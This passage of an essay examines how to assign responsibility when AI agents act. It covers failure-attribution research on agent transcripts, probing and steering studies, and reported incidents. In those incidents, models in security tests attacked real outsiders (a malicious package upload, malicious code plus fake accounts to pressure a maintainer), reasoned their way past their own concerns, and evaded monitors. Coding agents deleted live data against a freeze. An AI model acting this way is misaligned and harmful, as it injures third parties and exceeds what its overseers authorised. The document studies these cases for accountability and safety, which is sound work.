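Meta also said that users can appeal. The 210 successful appeals in the Colombian case were valuable partly because they revealed a mistake in the bank. They did so because reviewers had looked at the cartoon and disagreed with the software. If a platform sends appeals to the same model with the same policy text, most will probably get the same answer, and the low success rate will make the original removals look sound. *Automated Transparency* notes that the DSA requires human involvement in complaint procedures. That should help in the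 EU, provided reviewers judge the post for themselves and can correct the rule, threshold or bank entry that led to its removal.

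## At what point in an AI agent's run is its action settled?

A moderation model usually gives one verdict on one post. An AI agent may take dozens of steps before it acts, such as reading files, calling tools and making notes, and any of them could have settled what it did. Some researchers search the transcript, the written record of the run, for the step that led to a bad outcome. Others examine the model's internal calculations to see whether they reveal a choice before the model has written any reasons for it.

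Suppose the retailer's customer is honest, and the transcript of the agent's run has five steps:

1. The agent opens the customer's file and finds the score of 0.93.
2. It requests the order history, but only for the past month.
3. It finds three orders to three different addresses and notes that this is typical of fraud.
4. It looks up disputed payments and finds none.
5. It proposes closing the account.

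A full year of orders would have shown that the customer regularly sends presents to these three addresses.

### Decisive errors

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed the definition that most later work uses. Let R be a run in which agents take turns to act, and let Z(R) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. An investigator takes a mistake at step t, replaces it with a correct action, keeps everything before it, and lets the later steps adjust. Call the new run Rₜ. The mistake is decisive if

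Z(R) = 1 and Z(Rₜ) = 0.

When a run contains several decisive mistakes, Zhang and colleagues treat the earliest as the main cause of the failure:

t* = min {t : Z(R) = 1 and Z(Rₜ) = 0}.

The decisive error is therefore the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. This is the but-for test with a rule for choosing among the steps that pass it. At the retailer, the decisive error is step 2, assuming the agent would have left the account alone after seeing a year of orders. A spelling mistake in the agent's notes would not be decisive, because correcting it would not have changed the outcome.

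The definition covers only runs that fail. If the customer had been a fraudster, the same five steps would have led to a correct closure and contained no decisive error, but the agent would still have chosen closure over a freeze at some point.

### The Who&When dataset

To test whether software could find decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The agents were trying to answer real-world questions, often by searching the web. An algorithm assembled most of the systems. The other runs, which are generally much longer, came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents.

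Three experts divided up the transcripts. For each transcript, they named the agent most responsible for the failure, the step where it went wrong, and the reason. The work took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, so they discussed the doubtful cases until everyone agreed, and then checked one another's work. The labels are expert judgments about what a correction would have done, so they are weaker evidence than rerunning the systems with the correction in place.

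Zhang and colleagues then had language models look for the mistake in each transcript in three ways: reading the whole transcript at once, reading one step at a time until they found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. In these first tests, the highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. For Magentic-One, no method found the right step more than 8.77% of the time.

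### How newer methods trace an error

A step can look wrong only because an earlier step was wrong. The retailer's agent makes its harmful proposal at step 5, so a model searching for the error may stop there instead of looking at earlier steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls this problem "downstream contamination".

Newer methods try to work out which steps depended on which. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, have a language model do this in four stages:

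1. It links each step to the earlier steps whose instructions or results it used.
2. It lists the steps that may have violated the requirements of the task.
3. It traces where each suspected error came from, and whether later steps adopted, amplified or corrected it.
4. It judges whether a correct alternative was available at each plausible error, and whether that alternative would have led to success.

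In one run, a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and the wrong total, five films instead of six, appeared at step 19. The table was correct and listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the second agent left the film out of its comparison. The method attributed the error to step 16, as the human experts had.

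*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) works backward from the step where the failure became visible. It also looks separately for loops, in which agents keep repeating an approach that isn't working. Without that search, accuracy on the short runs fell from 50% to 33%. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first forms a hypothesis from the whole transcript and then tests the steps connected to it.

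Recent models also do much better than the 2025 ones without any special method. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked several of them to find the step.

| Method | Correct step, short runs | Correct step, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, best results | 53.2% | 24.1% |
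| Liao and colleagues | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 46.0% | 39.3% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. For example, Wang and colleagues gave their method the right answer to each question, while Liao and colleagues did not. Deng and colleagues report results for all the runs combined, with a best of 52.7% for the step and 72.3% for the agent. Combined the same way, Liao and colleagues' method would score about 45% for the step.

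Deng and colleagues also tested their method on 300 text transcripts from Who&When Pro, a newer dataset whose creators inserted errors into runs. The method found the right step 80.3% of the time, but most of the improvement seems to come from the dataset. When the same underlying model read each transcript in one pass, it found the right step in 17.9% of the original runs and 69.7% of the Pro runs. Unlike an inserted error, whose location is known, a natural failure may have several plausible origins.

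If so, some of the remaining "mistakes" on the original dataset may be reasonable disagreements with the three experts. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly attributes earlier low scores largely to the assumption that every failure has one correct explanation.

### When several corrections would have worked

The retailer's agent could have saved the customer's account at three points. It could have asked for a year of orders at step 2, treated the addresses as inconclusive at step 3, or proposed a freeze at step 5. The earliest-error rule selects only step 2.

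*HPFA* (2026) defends the rule by arguing that later repairable steps are consequences of the first. This is plausible for step 3, where the agent probably misread the addresses because it had seen so few orders. It is less plausible for step 5. Even with only a month of orders, the agent could have proposed a freeze, which is easy to reverse, so choosing closure was a new mistake.

Zhang and colleagues' definition hides this mistake because, after a correction, it adjusts the later actions "to ensure correctness". Fixing step 2 therefore gets credit for repairing step 5 as well. *HPFA* instead has the system redo the later steps, so the agent could still go wrong at step 5. But a language model's output varies between runs, so a corrected run may succeed by luck.

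Suppose the retailer's engineers rerun the agent many times. With a month of orders, it proposes closure in 90% of reruns. With a year of orders, the rate falls to 70%, and if they correct step 3 instead, it falls to 10%. Step 2 is still the earliest step whose correction can lead to success, but correcting step 3 lowers the rate four times as much.

When no single correction is enough, Wang and colleagues define the decisive error as the step whose correction reduces the failure most. In one run, agents had to find a missing character in a computer program and answered "k" when the right answer was a backtick. The web-browsing agent had returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the coordinating agent passed them on unchecked at step 9, and a third agent made up a solution at step 12. Wang and colleagues judged that correcting step 8 or step 9 would have helped but not fully solved the problem,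 and they chose step 12 as the decisive error.

This seems a better rule for such cases, but they apply it by scoring each step on the improvement it adds after every earlier step has been corrected. A later step therefore gets no credit if an earlier correction has already fixed the run, even if correcting the later step alone would have been enough. The scores also come from a language model's simulation of the corrected run.

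Other researchers have changed the rule in ways that would matter to the retailer. Under the instructions in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), early exploration is normal, and the preferred answer is the first step at which the agent had enough information to act correctly but didn't. That could move the blame from the narrow search at step 2 to step 3 or step 5. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) favors earlier steps instead. It has a model reread the transcript, and on the third reading the model may change its answer only to an earlier cause, supported by an exact quotation.

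The tests in *POIROT* (2026), one of which uses a team of trading agents, require a yes-or-no verdict on every part of the system rather than a search for a single step. A prediction counts as correct only if all the verdicts are right. This is harder than identifying one step, but it suits failures with several independent causes.

For an engineer, the earliest error is a sensible default because fixing it may prevent the later ones. But a customer who asks "why not a freeze?" needs an explanation of step 5, even if everyone agrees that the first error was at step 2.

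### People who are not in the transcript

Suppose the agent asked for the customer's order history without specifying a period, and the tool returned only one month because an engineer had made that the default. The tool's description didn't mention the limit. The engineer made the important mistake, but a method that can only select steps from the transcript will attribute the failure to one of the agent's steps.

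*LongRCA Bench* (2026), a dataset of failures in long runs, has a rule that nearly covers this case. If one agent's instruction already contains the decisive error and another agent carries it out, the instruction is at fault. By the same reasoning, the engineer's default would be at fault here. But the rule requires both the faulty step and the responsible role to appear in the record.

The head of policy and the risk committee are missing for the same reason. Their choices took effect before the run began, and the clerk's approval may come after the transcript ends. So even a method that always agreed with the experts would show only which of the agent's steps went wrong, assuming the agent was the problem. Wang and colleagues describe their method as a diagnostic tool and warn against using it to assign accountability automatically. Their warning is good advice for the whole field, particularly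 since the best methods miss the right step in nearly half of ordinary failures.

### Predicting a choice from inside the model

A transcript also can't show when the agent settled on a choice within a step. The agent may write several paragraphs of reasoning before it proposes closure at step 5. That reasoning might have produced the proposal, but it's also possible that the model would have proposed closure whatever it wrote.

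As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that tries to predict something from them. If x is the list of activations and w is a list of weights, the probe estimates the probability that the model will call a tool as

p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)).

Researchers fit the weights on some examples and test the probe on others. They often report its AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random case where the model calls a tool than to a random case where it doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

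Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes to test whether models choose an action before or after reasoning about it. They studied Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two small models that write out their reasoning before acting. Both are open-weight, so anyone can download them and inspect their activations. The test questions came from two sets, When2Call and BFCL, and each included a request and a list of tools. Sometimes a tool was suitable, and sometimes the correct response was something else, such as asking for missing information.

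Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes' AUROC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and test, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The choice a probe detected at this point matched the one it detected at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, and the predictions at the end almost always matched what the model then did. The probes were noticeably less accurate about 5% of the way through the reasoning.

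### Changing a choice from inside the model

A signal that predicts a choice might have no effect on it. To find out, Esakkiraja and colleagues used *activation steering*, which changes the activations while the model is running. They subtracted the average activations in cases without a tool call from the average in cases with one. This gave them a direction, v, which they added to the model's activations:

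x′ = x + αv.

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative α pushes it away. They report that steering reversed between 7% and 79% of choices, depending on the model and the test. These were the results at the strongest settings, with 100 examples for each figure:

| Model and test | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
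| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering in an unrelated direction of similar size reversed no choices, so the effect was not simply the result of disturbing the model.

The written reasoning often changed to fit the new choice. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music, but under steering it produced reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100. Two other language models classified such changes. On When2Call, they agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, the model invented facts, settings or wishes of the user in its reasoning to justify the call. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it.

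These results show that fluent reasoning can accompany a choice that somebody pushed the model into making. They don't show that the model's state before reasoning was enough to determine the choice, because the researchers kept steering while the model wrote its reasoning and its answer. If a manager spent all morning urging the retailer's clerk to approve closure, the clerk might well do so, but we would learn little about what the clerk had intended at nine o'clock.

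### Early choices and late ones

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran similar experiments on five small models not specially trained to reason. The models answered yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, sports, social behavior and logic. Probes applied before any reasoning predicted the answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic questions.

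Logic was also where written reasoning helped most, raising one model's accuracy from 65% to 90%. This suggests the models worked out many of the logic answers while writing, whereas they could often spot an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima, immediately.

The researchers then replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, which changed at most 20% of the models' answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with misleading reasoning changed 52% to 78% of their answers about anachronisms. So the models could usually reach the same answer without the reasoning, but misleading reasoning could still change it. Cox and colleagues describe such an answer as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning something later can still overturn it.

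In another experiment, the choice formed late. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied when an assistant should join a group conversation or stay silent. Before Qwen3-8B began to reason, a probe predicted its choice with an AUROC of 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 from the conversation's text alone. After the reasoning, the AUROC was 0.976. They also trained a version of the model to choose immediately, without reasoning, and its choice was almost perfectly predictable from the start (0.997).

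The late figure needs some caution because, by the end of the reasoning, the model may already have written something like "I should speak now", and the probe may only be detecting that sentence. But Mendi and Bent had other evidence that reasoning mattered. Without reasoning, the original model spoke up at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23% when it reasoned first.

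Some of that difference came from having reasoning at all, whatever it contained. Cutting the reasoning short changed many choices, and replacing the missing part with neutral filler changed even more. After the researchers accounted for this, the content of the reasoning had a modest but reliable effect.

The three studies' results probably differ because some of their tasks are harder than others. A model can often tell from a request and a list of tools whether any tool will help. Deciding when to interrupt a conversation and working through a logic problem are harder. Models probably choose early when they can answer without writing out their reasoning, and later when they need that reasoning to reach an answer. The retailer's agent might therefore decide early to close an obviously fraudulent account but late to close a doubtful one, even though it applies the same rule to both.

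### Why a predictable choice may still be open

An action is settled only when realistic changes in what happens next would no longer alter it. In Mele's example, anyone who knows Al can predict at breakfast that he will unlock his office door, but the action isn't settled yet, because a fight inside the office could still make him walk away.

A probe may succeed partly because of what is in the question, rather than because the model has made a choice. In When2Call, the list of tools is sometimes empty. A probe could learn to recognize an empty list and correctly predict that the model won't call a tool. Mendi and Bent guard against this by comparing with the text alone, but Esakkiraja and colleagues' main results include no such comparison.

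The 80% agreement is also less decisive than it sounds, because the early and late signals would often agree by chance. A tool call is the right response in about 57% of the When2Call questions. If each signal independently indicated a call 57% of the time, the two would agree in 0.57² + 0.43² ≈ 51% of cases. Agreement above 80% is much higher than that, but the model's choice may still have changed in up to a fifth of cases. Some of those disagreements may instead be errors by the early probe.

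A probe can also detect information that the model fails to use. In Ye, Wong and colleagues' *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe identified the nesting depth of bracket sequences with 82% accuracy, but the model, Gemma-2-9B, got every bracket problem wrong.

Zheng and colleagues found a similar gap when they used probes to search for decisive errors. A probe on the small model Qwen 7B found the right step in 47.6% of the short Who&When runs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. They conclude that models hold more information about the failure than their answers show. That may be true, but only the probe was trained on the experts' labels. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), however, found that raw activations only weakly separated the step that caused a failure from the others.

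A more important limitation for agents is that the probing experiments tested single choices, with all the information already given to the model. The retailer's agent gathers information as it goes. A probe at step 1 might predict closure correctly because most accounts scoring 0.93 end up closed, but it can't draw on the order history, which the agent hasn't read yet.

The engineers could find out when the closure was settled by changing what the agent learns. For example, they could replace the result of step 4 with a record that the customer confirmed all three orders by phone, then rerun the agent 100 times from there. If it still proposes closure 95 times, the closure was practically settled by step 3, and looking up the disputed payments made little difference. If it does so only 20 times, the closure was still undecided after step 3. This test is less precise than a probe, but it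 better addresses the customer's question of whether anything could still have changed the outcome.

### Larger models

The models in these probing experiments have between 0.5 billion and 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which makes them much smaller than the models companies generally use for difficult work. The largest, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, showed the weakest evidence of early commitment. Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict its tool calls early, but the early signal agreed with the later one less often than in their two main models. Cox and colleagues found that steering had a negligible effect on its answers and early probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms.

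Cox and colleagues suspect that training which rewards a model for reasoning its way to correct answers makes those answers depend more on what the model writes. If so, the most capable reasoning models may settle their choices later than the small ones do. But more capable models can also answer harder questions without writing anything, which could make them settle their choices earlier. Neither the early nor the late result is a safe assumption about a particular company's agent.

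Outsiders often can't check directly when an action was settled, because a probe needs the model's activations. A retailer that rents a closed model, for example, receives only text, but it could still change a tool's result and run the agent again to see whether the action changes.

### Written reasoning as a record of the choice

Ye and colleagues measured how much each part of a model's written reasoning mattered. They corrupted one step, removed everything after it, and compared the model's preference for the correct answer before and after. If M is the original margin between the correct answer and its closest rival, and M′ is the margin after the change, the score is

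100 × (M − M′)/|M|.

A margin that fell from 4 to 1 would score 75. On a set of logic problems, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 84, so it relied heavily on its reasoning. Gemma-2-9B got 99% of the same problems right but averaged about −52, meaning its confidence in the correct answer rose when the researchers corrupted its reasoning. Across the three models tested, reasoning in the last 15% to 30% of the text generally had little or negative effect on the answer.

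An auditor who reads the retailer's transcript therefore can't assume that the agent proposed closure because of the three addresses, even if it gives that reason in its notes. The auditor can test the claim by editing the order history so that every order went to one address. If the agent proposes closure just as often but gives a different reason, the addresses probably didn't cause the proposal.

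Written reasoning is better evidence of what information the agent had than of why it acted. The trading agent described earlier noted a buyer's obvious error and then sold at 250 times the usual price. The note may not explain why the agent sold, but it shows that the error was on record before the sale, so anyone at the firm who was reading the notes could have stopped the sale.

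## Who decided when AI agents broke into outside systems or destroyed data?

In 2026, models taking security tests attacked unrelated companies and people. The models had often written that their targets were simulated, and investigators had to judge how far to trust this written reasoning. If the models believed it, most of the fault would seem to lie with the people who set up the tests, but the models' own choices matter more if they were making excuses.

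Anthropic found four such incidents in tests of its Claude models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, found another in its testing in July. Both organizations were running "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of text.

| Layer | Anthropic's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-setting | The prompts said there was no internet access and set no limits on where to search | The task named three target networks and a few systems to leave alone |
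| Deployment approval | Anthropic and its testing partner ran the tests without noticing that the internet was reachable | AISI provided internet access on purpose |
| Runtime choice | The models attacked real organizations | The model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project |
| Human approval | None | None |
| Execution | The test machines sent the models' commands to real systems | The same |

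Both organizations had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, because they wanted to measure what the models could do.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and deleted a user's account.

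The other two incidents began when the practice target became unreachable. In one, the test environment shut down the target machine on schedule, and an internal research model searched for other targets and broke into an unrelated organization's system. In the other, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own access to the target and tried to quit, but the quit command didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and also broke into an outsider's machine.

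Anthropic first blamed the set-up. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July before the company found the Opus 4.6 case, called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that runs a model and its tools, and alignment here means a model reliably acts as its developers intend. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, so the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that whatever they found was part of the exercise.

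By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. It now judged that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

The misconfiguration explains how Mythos 5 reached the real PyPI, but not why the model went ahead after writing, early in the run, that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". The model then dismissed this concern, partly because the system clock showed the year 2026, which was correct.

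To test whether the model could have recognized that it was dealing with a real system, Anthropic showed the results of its tool calls one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the results as signs of a real system after only 1% of its actions.

The researchers also reran the model from just before it committed to the upload, with stronger signs that the internet was real. It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of these reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with the upload about 45% of the time in both cases. So it does not seem to have continued because it believed everything was simulated.

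The people in charge had told Mythos 5 something false, and a human contractor might have trusted them too. That is a fair defense of the model's first few steps but a poor one of the rest, because the model went as far as looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. A contractor who had to do that would probably have called the client.

### Changing one layer at a time

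Anthropic's other reruns come close to answering what would have happened if one layer had been different.

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in scope | It stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came last, but in 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier |
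| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | It engaged with the target in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Research model | Permission to quit if the environment failed | It quit every time within four turns of losing its target |

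Opus 4.7 already knew the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference. It assumed that it had permission. When researchers asked whether it was authorized, it said yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had authorized it, it always said that nobody had. A sentence in the prompt about which systems were off limits would probably have prevented this attack. The missing sentence and the model's failure to consider who had authorized it both pass the but-for test.

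The research model stopped its attack when it recognized a real company's name, but when researchers reran it from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. This makes the case less encouraging than it seemed in July, when Anthropic cited the stop as a good sign.

The reminder to Mythos 5 was much less effective after three turns of the model's own activity. These runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a prohibition in the first line of the prompt may have little influence on the model's thousandth action, even though the policy-setter never withdrew it.

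A check on each action would have helped in some cases. Anthropic estimates that Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, but it flagged about 50% when researchers hid the model's written reasoning from it. A human reviewer who relied on the model's explanations might also have missed these actions.

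People at Anthropic also partly shaped the model's choices at runtime. Before releasing Mythos 5, they trained two versions. One practiced on impossible tasks, where it could earn a reward only by accepting failure. The other was trained without those tasks and was also penalized for asking the user unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now says that leaving out the impossible tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behavior.

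The tracing condition requires a person who understood the system and could expect blame for its effects. This case is a good candidate, but the staff who chose the second version understood less than the condition requires, because they had seen only a small drop in that version's alignment scores, within the range they were used to.

### The UK replays

In the worst of AISI's runs, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

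People disagreed about who or what was at fault, partly because this time the model's internet access was not an accident. According to The Record, AISI said that its own design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree". The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled safeguards. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told *Scientific American* (*AI agents went rogue again*) that the common failure in this and similar incidents was a lack of monitoring, and that "you just don't test without monitoring". In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) accepted that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves, but concluded that alignment failures had also contributed.

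*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the model's part by varying only the information the model had. In long runs, an agent periodically replaces its transcript with a summary so that it doesn't run out of space. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, corrected misleading words, such as "personas" for the people the model was targeting, and added up to 16 clarifications. These included statements that attacking the project would affect real people, that the maintainer was outside the exercise's authorized targets, and that the attack could not lead to the flag.

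The researchers ran 225 replays, 25 at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Other software simulated the results of the model's tool calls, so nothing reached the real internet. The model had up to 50 turns in each replay, and the researchers recorded whether it continued the attack or prepared to. They also asked copies of the model directly whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

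With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 replays, a result compatible with a true continuation rate as low as about 89%.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the model to undo what it had already done to the maintainer. Attacks fell from 25 to 3.

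The instructions made a large difference, but only when they were explicit about what to do. Someone who gives an agent only facts to keep it in bounds is relying on it to infer what it should not do, and this agent didn't. The original prompt may have made matters worse, because it instructed the model not to give up if its first approach failed and to try different methods.

The three remaining attacks are harder to interpret. The prohibition appeared in the model's own summary. An operator would normally put one in the prompt, where it might have influenced the model more. The same summary also listed ways to continue the attack among its next steps. An employee who found both in a handover note would be confused, but most would ask before attacking.

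The replays show that a lack of information doesn't excuse the model's actions. It could draw the right conclusion when asked, but it didn't act on it. It therefore failed Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, because its behavior did not vary with the most important moral fact. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning" aimed at completing the task. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and the model made more of them as the attack went on.

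This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a single line about the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its package. That line appeared in a tool's output just before the model had to act, while AISI's clarifications were scattered through a long summary of an attack already under way. The momentum that weakened Anthropic's reminders could explain the difference, but no experiment has directly compared the two situations.

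Järviniemi and colleagues also tested different models on the same task, using 100 invented scenarios with similar instructions. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Claude Opus 5, and 0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. With the same permissions, the outcome depended heavily on the model.

Some models may behave worse than their low figures suggest. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it expected practical obstacles. The newer Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, so they might behave worse when they don't suspect one. GPT-6 Astra usually stated, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% is also hard to generalize to real systems.

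### Deleted data at Replit and Amazon

Nobody asked the agents in two commercial accidents to attack anything. In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, a programming platform, deleted the live database of an app that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which the consultancy Digitalis describes as an explicit instruction to make no further changes without permission.

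Lemkin had forbidden the deletion at the policy-setting layer, but the freeze existed only as text for the model to read. Replit had approved a product in which the agent could still change the live database without anyone confirming the command, and the database carried out the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, the agent's choice would have destroyed only test data.

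By the authority test, neither Lemkin nor Replit decided to delete the database. Only the agent chose deletion, and it did so at runtime. Replit's design decision left nothing to stop the agent, and fixing that design was more useful than fixing the agent's choice.

Amazon's case is more disputed. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption to a service that customers use to track their cloud spending the previous December. Engineers had let the tool make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that this was user error, not AI error. The company said that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change.

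Amazon is right about why the deletion was possible. Narrower permissions or a second person's approval would probably have kept the service up, and the company later required peer review for access to live systems. But broad permissions don't explain why the environment was deleted rather than changed in some other way. If an engineer with the same excessive permissions had deleted it by hand, Amazon would still have wanted to know why the engineer chose to do that.

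Its reply would be stronger if the engineer had seen the words "delete and recreate" and approved them. The phrase "broader than expected" suggests instead that nobody had considered whether the tool should be able to do this.

### Owners, users and several agents

In the Replit case, one customer gave instructions to one agent. *Agents of Chaos*, a study that Natalie Shapira, Chris Wendler and colleagues published in February 2026, examined agents that each had an owner but could also receive messages from other people. The team gave the agents email accounts, file storage, lasting memory and access to a group chat, and twenty researchers interacted with them over two weeks.

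In one case, someone asked an agent they did not own to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting individual messages, so it wiped its local email setup. That damaged the owner's system but left the message on the email provider's server.

The researchers ask who was at fault: the outsider who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not restricted who could give it orders, the developers who gave it such wide access to the computer, or the company that trained the model. The outsider supplied the goal but not the method, and had no authority over the owner's email. The owner had allowed the agent to use the computer but knew nothing about the request. Only the agent chose to wipe the email set-up, and it would not have needed to if it had had a tool for deleting one message.

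When several agents work together, an instruction can come from other software. The study also describes unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another. An investigator who looked only at the second agent's run would find that it followed a message from the first agent. To find out who set the policy, the investigator would need the first agent's records and the name of whoever had been talking to it.

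### When an earlier permission is the decision

In all these cases, an earlier permission or a missing restriction made the harm possible. Whether that counts as the decision depends on how much was left to be decided later. A person who tells an agent to delete a particular database has decided to delete it, but giving the agent a password that would work on any database is not a decision to delete one.

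Standing permissions, such as the rules that Claude Code's users write, fall between these two. If a rule plainly covers deleting files in a certain folder, a later deletion there only carries out the plan. But permissions, like prohibitions, have what Hart called a penumbra of unclear cases. If the agent uses the same rule to remove something the user would never have thought of, such as the only copy of a customer list, its choice settles more than the permission does.

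A practical test is to ask whether careful people and most other models would have done the same thing with the same permission. If they would, the permission largely determined the outcome; otherwise, the model's choice at runtime deserves most of the attention. By this test, Mythos 5's attack on the maintainer was the model's choice, since Claude Opus 5 rarely did anything similar under comparable instructions. The case of the early Opus 4.6 is less clear. The broken quit command kept it working on a task it had tried eight times to abandon, but nothing forced it to enter an outsider's machine.

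Who decided can depend on whether the question is about one run or many. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, or 21%, so internet access alone did not determine what happened in any one run. But if every run carried a 21% risk, the chance of no incidents in all 43 was 0.79⁴³, or about 1 in 24,000. Approving the whole series therefore made at least one incident nearly certain, while the model's choices determined which runs had one.

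AISI didn't know that figure beforehand, and said the behavior was more extensive and severe than it had anticipated. An organization that approved the same tests today, with the same model and access, would know the figure, so it could no longer describe the next attack as only the model's decision.

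## What must be recorded, and who answers for the outcome?

That argument works only if someone can show later what the organization knew when it gave its approval. AISI and Anthropic could investigate their incidents because they had kept long transcripts and could rerun the models from chosen points. Most organizations keep much less. If the retailer's customer complains in March about an account that closed in January, the company may have only a few log lines and a policy that somebody has since edited.

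### A record for the account closure

To rerun a case with one layer changed, as many of the tests require, an auditor needs a copy of everything that could have varied. For this customer, with invented details, the record might look like this:

| Layer | What to keep | Entry for this closure |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-setting | The rule in force, its author and the alternatives considered | Version 7: the company *may* close accounts above 0.9. The head of policy also considered 0.8 and 0.95 |
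| Deployment approval | Who approved the system, on what evidence and with what conditions | The risk committee, after a trial in which clerks caught 12 of 20 planted mistakes. A clerk must approve every closure |
| Runtime choice: set-up | Model version, instructions, tools and their default settings | Prompt version 12. The order-history tool returns one month unless the agent asks for more |
| Runtime choice: inputs and output | Everything the agent received, what it could have proposed and what it did propose | Score 0.93, three orders to three addresses, no disputed payments. The agent could propose closure, a freeze or nothing, and proposed closure |
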